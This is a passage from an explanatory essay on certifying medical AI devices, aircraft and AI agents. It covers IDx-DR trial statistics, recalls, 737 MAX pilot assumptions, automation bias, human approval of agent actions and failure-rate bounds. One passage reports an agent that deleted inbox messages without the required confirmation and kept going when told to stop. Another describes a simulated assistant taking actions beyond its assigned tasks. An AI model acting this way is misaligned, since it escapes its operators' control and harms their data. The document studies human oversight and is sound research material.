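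A 510(k) clearance is therefore a comparison, and its worth depends on what the agency knew about the predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a critique from August 2026, argues that gaps in evidence carry over from one predicate to the next, and that many predicates never had rigorous clinical tests. A chain can also start from good evidence, as with IDx-DR, which entered the market through De Novo classification with a trial of its own. According to Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the maker later sought clearance for version 2.3 by comparing it with version 2.0.

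### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and doctors can treat it best when they find it early. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams on the recommended schedule. The IDx-DR software is meant for use in family doctors' offices. It returns a result of either "refer the patient to an eye care professional" or "screen again in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). No specialist looks at the pictures of the retina first.

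Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The study excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the images, staff tried again, and if repeated attempts failed, they used drops to widen the patient's pupils.

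Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned each retina in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. The software was scored against their grades. IDx, the maker, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the study ended.

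The two main measures were **sensitivity**, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the system flags, and **specificity**, the share of everyone else whom it clears. The targets were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%.

Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity was 90.7%. The sensitivity estimate is above its target, but the interval extends below the target, so the trial is compatible with a true sensitivity of 83%. The 25 missed cases were mostly milder ones, and the system flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy,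 the most advanced form.

This is a failure-rate claim with most of its parts stated, including the kind of use, the rate and the confidence. Forty people lacked a reference grading, but even if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, above the 75% floor.

### What one positive result means

A patient who has just received a positive result wants to know something else: how likely she is to have the disease. This is the **positive predictive value**, and it depends on how common the disease is among people like her. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π,

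P(disease | positive) = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)].

In the trial, about 24% of people had the disease. The system gave 173 correct positive results and 65 false ones, so a positive result was right 73% of the time. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, then 1,000 of every 10,000 are ill. At the trial's rates of detecting the disease and clearing people without it, the system would flag 874 of those 1,000 patients and 942 of the 9,000 who are not ill.

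| | Trial (about 24% ill) | Clinic (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results that are right | 173 of 238 (73%) | 874 of 1,816 (48%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 25 of 581 (4.3%) | 126 of 8,184 (1.5%) |

The software, the label and the FDA's decision are the same in both places, but a patient who tests positive probably has the disease in one and probably doesn't in the other. (With the adjusted specificity, the two figures are about 75% and 51%, so the second patient's chances are roughly even.) A clinic with 10% prevalence needn't be unusual. The trial's prevalence was partly a result of its design, because midway through it began specifically recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Among the 500 participants who joined without this extra selection, 97 (19%) had the disease.

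Based on the trial's raw counts, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 8.3, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The starting odds depend on the patient, and the trial doesn't provide them. If a doctor reasonably puts a recently diagnosed patient's chance of disease at 2%, a positive result raises it to about 15%. The multiplier is also an average, so it may be different for that patient.

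The authorisation can still be reasonable despite this. A false positive mainly leads to a visit to an eye specialist, who examines the patient before treating anything, and a false negative usually means a year's delay. A positive predictive value of 48% may be quite acceptable in a screening test, though it would be alarming if the next step were surgery.

### Who disappears into the average?

The main argument for judging devices by their average effects is that patients may do worse without them. Earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues put the average sensitivity of ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly at 33%, 34% and 73%, measured on the same scale of disease. If half of patients attend an examination that catches 73% of cases, it finds about 37% of all cases. If a test in the family doctor's office reached 80% of patients and caught 87% of cases, it would find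 about 70%. A regulator who insisted on near certainty for each patient would have kept IDx-DR off the market, and more people would probably have gone blind. FDA guidance on uncertainty in these decisions likewise refers to "timely access" to devices whose probable benefits outweigh their probable risks.

Critics reply that a device can have a good average and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose that ten of the 198 people with disease in the trial belonged to a group in which the system caught only half the cases. If it caught 5 of those ten and 168 of the other 188, the total would be 173, the same as in the trial. Analysing the group separately would still have left its true sensitivity uncertain, because 5 out of 10 is compatible with anything from about 19% to 81%.

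Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 people were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease, too few for any analysis to find much. Sensitivity and specificity also exclude people without complete results, who included 34 of the 265 Black participants (13%) and 34 of the 557 white participants (6%). The paper reports no significant difference by race between people with and without complete results, and more than half of the missing results were due to the reference grading, not the software.

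One defence is that the system has separate detectors for particular kinds of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this damage looks the same in people of every race. That is a reason to expect similar performance, though it would be a weaker one for a system that learned its own cues. It isn't conclusive, because the same trial found lower specificity in people under 65, which the paper attributes to a membrane that is shinier in younger eyes and can resemble a sign of disease.

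Regulators can also argue that trials large enough to test every group would be unaffordable. The trial's planners calculated that they needed 149 people with disease. To find that many in a group that makes up 1.5% of participants, they would have had to enrol about 41,000 people by ordinary recruitment, but a study that recruited only from that group would need about 620. Such studies are feasible for a few groups where there is a specific reason for concern, although each would still be expensive for one device and nobody could run them for every combination of age, race and other illness. Where no such study has been done, the label could at least state how many members of each group the trial included.

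### Outside the approved conditions

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The agency regulates what makers sell and how they promote it, but US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other patients and purposes, which is called **off-label use**. A doctor may have good reasons to screen a 17-year-old with IDx-DR, but the trial provides no failure rate for that patient.

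Conditions can also change in ways that no one would call off-label. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. The patients were aged 8 to 92, and some already had serious eye disease. Staff didn't use drops to widen pupils and couldn't retake pictures once the software had rejected them. They failed to get any image from 10.5% of patients, and the software couldn't analyse the images of a further 26.1%. In the American trial, only 4% of people with a reference grading got no result, but almost a quarter had needed the drops.

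The German results came from different patients, a different procedure and a different measure of success, so they don't show that the American trial was wrong, but they do show which conditions mattered. Among patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm, the software could analyse only 32%. One nurse got no image from 15.8% of patients, another from 3.3%. Nearly half of one medical student's images were unusable on the first day, but none were on the fourth. Skipping the drops to save time may seem like a small change to a clinic, but for an older patient with small pupils it could matter more than any other change.

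When the system gave an answer in Germany, it matched the specialist's severity grade in 54.2% of patients, and rated the disease too severe in 41.0% and too mild in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates the less dangerous error. Overestimates may still lengthen specialists' waiting lists, which would delay care for other people.

The doctor has to handle some of the cases that approval doesn't cover. If a patient with a negative result mentions new floaters, the doctor should still send her to a specialist, since the trial excluded people with that symptom. A negative result also doesn't mean that a patient's eyes are healthy. In the trial, the system didn't flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The system wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, but a patient who hears that her eye test was fine may not know that.

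### Reports and recalls

Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. This reporting works best for failures that people notice, such as an infusion pump stopping. But if a screening device misses a case of retinopathy, the patient goes home reassured, and a doctor who finds the disease two years later may not connect it with the earlier test. Even if the doctor does, the missed case isn't clearly a malfunction, because a device with a published sensitivity of 87% is expected to miss some cases.

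A maker may recall a product that it or the FDA concludes is faulty. A recall often means a correction, such as a software update, rather than removal from the market. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Some 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate an earlier study found for 510(k) devices in general.

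Lee and colleagues also sorted devices by whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% CI 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a June 2026 cohort study, also found that missing information on clinical studies was one of the strongest factors in recall risk.

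Missing clinical tests could plausibly have led to recalls, since testing should catch some faults before sale, but the association doesn't prove that they did. The adjustment didn't include how many units were in use, and a widely sold device gives people more chances to notice a fault. Differences in use might also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Because recalls depend on people noticing faults, a low recall rate can mean either that a device works well or that nobody is checking.

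Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests before clearance, or letting clearance lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option suits claims about failure rates well, because a few months of ordinary use can provide far more cases than a trial. But someone has to find out which patients were actually ill. A clinic that sends only patients who test positive to a specialist will learn about false positives but almost nothing about missed cases, so it would also have to send a random sample of those who test negative.

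Recalls are also a poor way to learn about subgroups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Clinical studies were available for only 13 of the 43, and just one of those gave separate information for men and women.

### Approving changes in advance

FDA regulation requires a well-controlled study to use a test device that is "standardized in its composition or design and performance". The locked version of IDx-DR met this requirement. But makers of AI devices often want to retrain their software on new data, and a significant change ordinarily requires a new submission.

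A **predetermined change control plan** can spare the maker a new review for each change. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them. Weapons reviewers decide after a change whether it was material enough for a new review, whereas a change control plan settles much of that question beforehand.

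The certificate then covers every version that the maker can reach through the permitted changes and that passes the agreed tests, including versions that don't exist yet. This is reasonable if the tests are good, since patients benefit when makers fix known faults quickly. But the agency has to rely more on the procedure, which can pass a series of updates that add up to a worse device. Suppose a plan allows each update to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity from the previous version. After five updates, a system that began at 87% could be at 82%, below IDx-DR's original target, even though every update passed. A sensible plan would also compare each version with a fixed minimum. Devices cleared through a chain of 510(k) predicates can get worse in the same way.

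An update that improves average performance may also harm particular patients. Suppose the old version catches 174 of 200 cases and the new one catches 178. The new version may have found ten cases that the old one missed, and missed six that the old one found. A regulator would rightly prefer the new version, but those six patients would have been better off with the old one. If their cases have something in common, such as the camera used, the maker can try to fix the fault. A plan that requires the maker to list these newly missed cases is therefore better than one that requires only the new total.

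### Devices that write their own answers

IDx-DR gives one of two diagnoses or reports that it cannot read the images. A generative AI device might draft a radiology report or talk with a patient, and may word its answer differently each time. By autumn 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI components but no generative ones, according to MedTech Dive. But generative products are close to the market. The agency has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to tools that draft reports from chest X-rays. It also runs a pilot programme in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

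In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Medical Device Network reported the agency's view that tests on old data and static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world settings. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

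The paper acknowledges that the usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not be practical because the possible range "may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by the examination and licensing of doctors. Makers would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists options for the second step, including standardised patient interactions and shadow deployment, which normally means that the device processes real cases while clinicians decide without it. Not every device would need a prospective trial.

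Like approval of a device, a medical licence is a finding about competence and doesn't predict each diagnosis. But examiners know roughly what a good exam result implies about a person, because generations of doctors have taken such exams and then practised under supervision. Nobody has a comparable record for generative models. A model's blind spot can also affect every hospital that uses it on the same day, rather than only one doctor's patients.

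Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sees the two stages as essentially familiar engineering checks under new names. Lenz thinks a more basic gap is that the paper doesn't discuss how makers should specify what a device with varied outputs is supposed to do, although any pass mark would have to come from that specification. Writing the specification was simple for IDx-DR, because each patient either had more than mild disease or didn't. But two good radiologists may write quite different reports on the same scan, so someone has to decide which omissions count as errors before measuring an error rate.

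The proposals would still tie a certificate to an intended use. The agency would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose foundation model it runs on. Foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to refer to, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use. Device makers would need ways to detect when a supplier has updated the model. A change control plan helps less with such updates, because performance can drift without a change the device maker planned.

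The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that earlier guidance already allowed such a trade but the agency has been reluctant to make it. That caution seems right for some devices and excessive for others. If a drafting tool leaves out a line that a radiologist always checks, monitoring will reveal the fault quickly and with little harm. But if a device wrongly reassures patients about a slow-growing cancer, monitoring may reveal nothing for years, and the first patients will be exposed to a risk that a trial would have uncovered.

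The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that they are best equipped to evaluate their products. This is fair for error rates, which a single hospital could hardly measure. But a developer who knows that one draft report in 2,000 omits a tumour doesn't know which one. Only someone who looks at the scan can catch the omission, and clinicians may rely too heavily on a draft that looks complete.

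## Can a human operator make up the difference?

Many certificates depend on a trained person who keeps the system within its conditions of use and catches its mistakes. Civil aviation shows this dependence clearly because it requires separate approvals for the design, the aircraft and the flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a **type certificate** once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets FAA regulations. Each aircraft then needs its own **airworthiness certificate**, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely. Before each scheduled airline flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must agree to a **release**, considering the weather, the fuel and any equipment that isn't working.

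The type certificate is design-level. The release is close to an instance-level judgement, which the captain keeps making throughout the flight. But these decisions are not fully separate, because engineers who analyse a design have to make assumptions about what pilots will do when part of it fails.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Pilots could also use two other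 switches to cut off electrical control of the stabiliser.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later examined how Boeing had assessed the danger that MCAS would act on a false reading. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots in an engineering simulator responded to a stabiliser that moved as MCAS would have moved it. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to correct it, and use the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The passage NTSB quotes doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this rating determined the safety requirements for the systems behind MCAS.

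The simulator tests left out the cause of the fault, so the pilots did not have to deal with the warnings that come with it. When a sensor falsely reports a high angle of attack, the captain's control column shakes to warn of a stall, and alerts appear because the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. While the crew dealt with the warnings, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, though not fully at the end, and all 189 people on board died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew apparently used the cut-out switches, but the stabiliser was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The electrical control seems to have been on again shortly before impact. MCAS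 acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately accounted for the effect of many simultaneous alerts in its assumptions. The NTSB's chairman described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what the crews experienced. The board worked from preliminary accident data and did not analyse the pilots' actions, so its report can't be used to determine how much training or maintenance contributed.

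The reasoning behind such an assessment has a simple form. Write f for how often the system does something that will cause harm unless a person intervenes, and m for the share of those occasions on which the person fails to prevent it:

P(harm) = f × m.

A manufacturer can tolerate a fairly high f if m is tiny. But m has to be the pilots' failure rate *once the fault has happened*. In the 737 MAX, one bad sensor both triggered MCAS and filled the cockpit with distracting warnings, so tests in a quiet simulator probably made m look much lower than it was. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002 that no methods were available for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

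The backup agent's certificate relies on the same multiplication. In the earlier example, harm followed one deletion job in 500 without human confirmation and one in 100,000 with it. For both figures to be right, technicians have to stop 199 of every 200 harmful deletions.

### How often readers catch a machine's mistakes

Researchers call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions **automation bias**. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

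| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate was also high, at 30%. Radiologists would probably lose faith in a real tool that was wrong that often, though they might check a more reliable one even less.

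In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a real commercial tool. They had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cases that it wrongly flagged, they did better with the tool, clearing 39% instead of 21%. Dismissing a false alarm seems to be easier than noticing that an alarm is missing. The study was a small pilot with far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and Taib and colleagues urge caution in interpreting it, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.

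The result still matters for anyone who estimates m. These readers missed 29% of the cancers that the tool would miss when they worked alone, and 61% when they used the tool. A certifier who measured the readers and the tool separately and multiplied their miss rates would have underestimated, by a factor of about two, how often both would miss a cancer.

AI support can still make radiologists more accurate overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, were more accurate on average with an approved AI tool. Suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working alone find 85% of those 90 and 71% of the 10 it misses, about 84 in all. With the tool, they find 95% of the 90 and 39% of the 10, about 89 in all. A hospital should probably use this tool, but it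 shouldn't expect its radiologists to catch the tool's misses as often as they would alone.

Very experienced readers can sometimes resist automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, 19 of the inexperienced readers' 30 ratings were "unremarkable" without AI, but only 7 of 30 were with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. This supports certificates that specify who may operate a system, though the very experienced group was small and the errors were all false alarms.

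### Clicking "approve"

People who use AI agents often face far more decisions than a radiologist does, and most look trivial. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone says little about whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, saw one clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

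Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automatic checks. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and a developer whose production database is at risk may check commands more carefully. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did would still miss most of them.

If the hospital's technicians caught 13.6% of harmful deletions, confirmation would reduce harm from one job in 500 to only about one in 580. A hospital with 50 deletion jobs a day would lose needed records about every 12 days, rather than every five and a half years. Even if the technicians caught 90%, the hospital would lose needed records about every 100 days. An authority that certifies the agent "with confirmation on" therefore needs a measured value of m, which it could get by planting harmful deletions among ordinary ones in a test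 system, as Anthropic did with commands.

Fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven, although answering 18 prompts is not very tiring. Some approvals were reasonable, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%.

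Another group in the same study set rules in advance for spending, messages, deletions and private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions that the assistant asked about. This group blocked the fewest out-of-task actions, but participants reported a strong sense of control under every design.

Careful people may also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote short Python functions with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants were told that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. For example, one function ignored refunds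 when it added up a customer's bill. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In 34 of the 43 misses with a valid rating, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking operators how sure they are is a poor way to estimate m.

### What an operator needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a person to reduce risk reliably. The person must be able to take an action that averts the harm ("causal power"), and must know that the risk is imminent and which action would help ("epistemic access"). They must also want to prevent the harm and be in control of their own conduct. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives being tired or drunk as examples of lacking that control.

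The technician who approves tonight's deletions may well want to check them properly, but whether she can depends partly on how much time she has. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into making the repair. But if each of the hospital's 50 daily jobs needed 11 minutes of attention, the technician would spend more than nine hours a day on them.

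She also needs information that the agent lacks, because otherwise she can only repeat its judgement. A colleague who heard that a ward renamed its storage volume has such information, but the list of files on the approval screen may not help anyone who hasn't heard this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's action may not itself contain what people need to know to judge it. Skill matters too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, so a certificate should probably require skill in the task and not just familiarity with the tool.

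An operator's authority to stop the system helps little if the stop comes too late. The Ethiopian crew had switches that disabled MCAS, but the aircraft was still hard to hold level after they used them. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It deleted messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Operators also need to be able to use their authority without being punished for it. If a hospital reprimands technicians whenever a held job fills up the storage, they will soon stop holding jobs.

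The need that designers most often neglect may be a signal of when the system is likely to be wrong. If the agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 500 jobs, a technician who handles 50 a day will see one about every ten days, among hundreds of harmless lists. Participants in the coding study readily spotted faulty code when a visible test failed. They also found 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. (Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades so fast.)

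A system that flags the right cases for review can save its operators a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, presumably because the second gave a better indication of which cases needed attention. For the backup agent, a warning that a volume's name changed today might be more useful than a request for confirmation every time, although it would catch only a fault that somebody had foreseen. More warnings aren't always better. The 737 MAX crews had several, and the NTSB recommended tools that would show pilots which action to take first.

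Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

### A crew that caught the fault

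Defenders of human oversight can point to the same Lion Air aircraft. On its previous flight, a different crew had the same false sensor reading, shaking control column and disagreeing instruments. After countering several nose-down movements, they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim system, but when he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once. He switched it off again, and the crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

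These pilots handled a combination of faults that Boeing's simulator tests had left out. They had enough time and a working switch, and turning it on and off gave them clear evidence of what was wrong. No automatic system on board did this for them. Trained people can do what certifiers hope they will, and the experiments do not show that operators are useless.

Still, NTSB counts this crew among the three whose responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. They succeeded, but they didn't act as quickly as the safety assessment required. Their success also didn't protect the next flight. The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but NTSB's account doesn't mention a report about the stabiliser, which was the information that the people who released the aircraft for its next flight needed most.

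Software users also seem to pay attention when a decision is infrequent and they can understand it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety, but people evidently read the plans. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners monitor agents depends on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. A design that interrupts them only for a few consequential steps therefore has a better chance of working than one that interrupts them for everything.

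### One operator, many agents

Attention becomes scarcer when one person runs several agents. If each agent raises a decisions an hour and a proper judgement takes t minutes, one person can supervise at most

N = 60 / (a × t)

agents. With ten decisions an hour at two minutes each, that is three agents, and the operator has no time for anything else. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* typically keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when needed, reviewing each item only when the work affects other teams.

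Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a technology company use AI agents to run three web tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The study had no comparison group doing one task at a time, so it can't show how much divided attention contributed. But the participants knew about agents and could see every step, and they still missed errors that would have changed the family's decision.

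In other cases nobody reviews the steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so about a third ran longer. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and some of its customers leave agents working overnight and look at the results in the morning.

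Reviewing only the result can work well when nothing irreversible has happened yet. A programmer can reject a proposed change to a program before it goes into use, whatever steps the agent took to write it. A reviewer at the hospital can't undo the deletion of a record unless the hospital has kept a recoverable copy, and then the copy is what protects the patient. An operator who sees none of the steps can still choose the tasks, limit the agent's access and leave automatic checks running. Those choices set the conditions of use before anyone knows what tonight's job will involve. For a harmful step that can't be undone and that no person sees in time, m is 1, so a certifier needs evidence about f itself.

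## How much testing would show that a system fails rarely enough?

The most direct evidence about f comes from test runs. Suppose the company that sells the backup agent builds a replica of a hospital's storage, lets the agent work through 10,000 deletion jobs with nobody checking, and finds that it destroyed no record anyone needed. This result makes high failure rates implausible, but it doesn't show that f is zero, since an agent that fails once in 50,000 jobs would pass the same test about 82% of the time. A short calculation shows how high f could plausibly be.

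### The rule of three

If the agent fails with probability p on each job, independently of the others, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n.

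By the **rule of three**, if a system passes n independent tests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the system could still fail about 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million uses. Showing that it fails at most once in 10 million uses takes about 30 million tests without a failure. One failure during the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

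The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's true failure rate were above the bound, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that this agent's rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The more often people will use the system, the lower its failure rate needs to be. The chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the failure rate per use. The table shows this chance for a hospital that runs 50 deletion jobs a day and for 400 such hospitals together.

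| True failure rate | Clean runs needed to support it as a bound | Chance of a failure within a year, one hospital | Same, 400 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 17% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.2% | 52% |

So an agent could complete the company's 10,000 runs without a failure and still be almost certain to destroy needed records at any given hospital within a year.

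### Aircraft and cars

Civil aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't an absurd target, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

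It is hard to show that software meets the target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

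Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test team is unlikely to meet a particular fault of that kind, but a million copies running continuously would hit it about 200 times a year.

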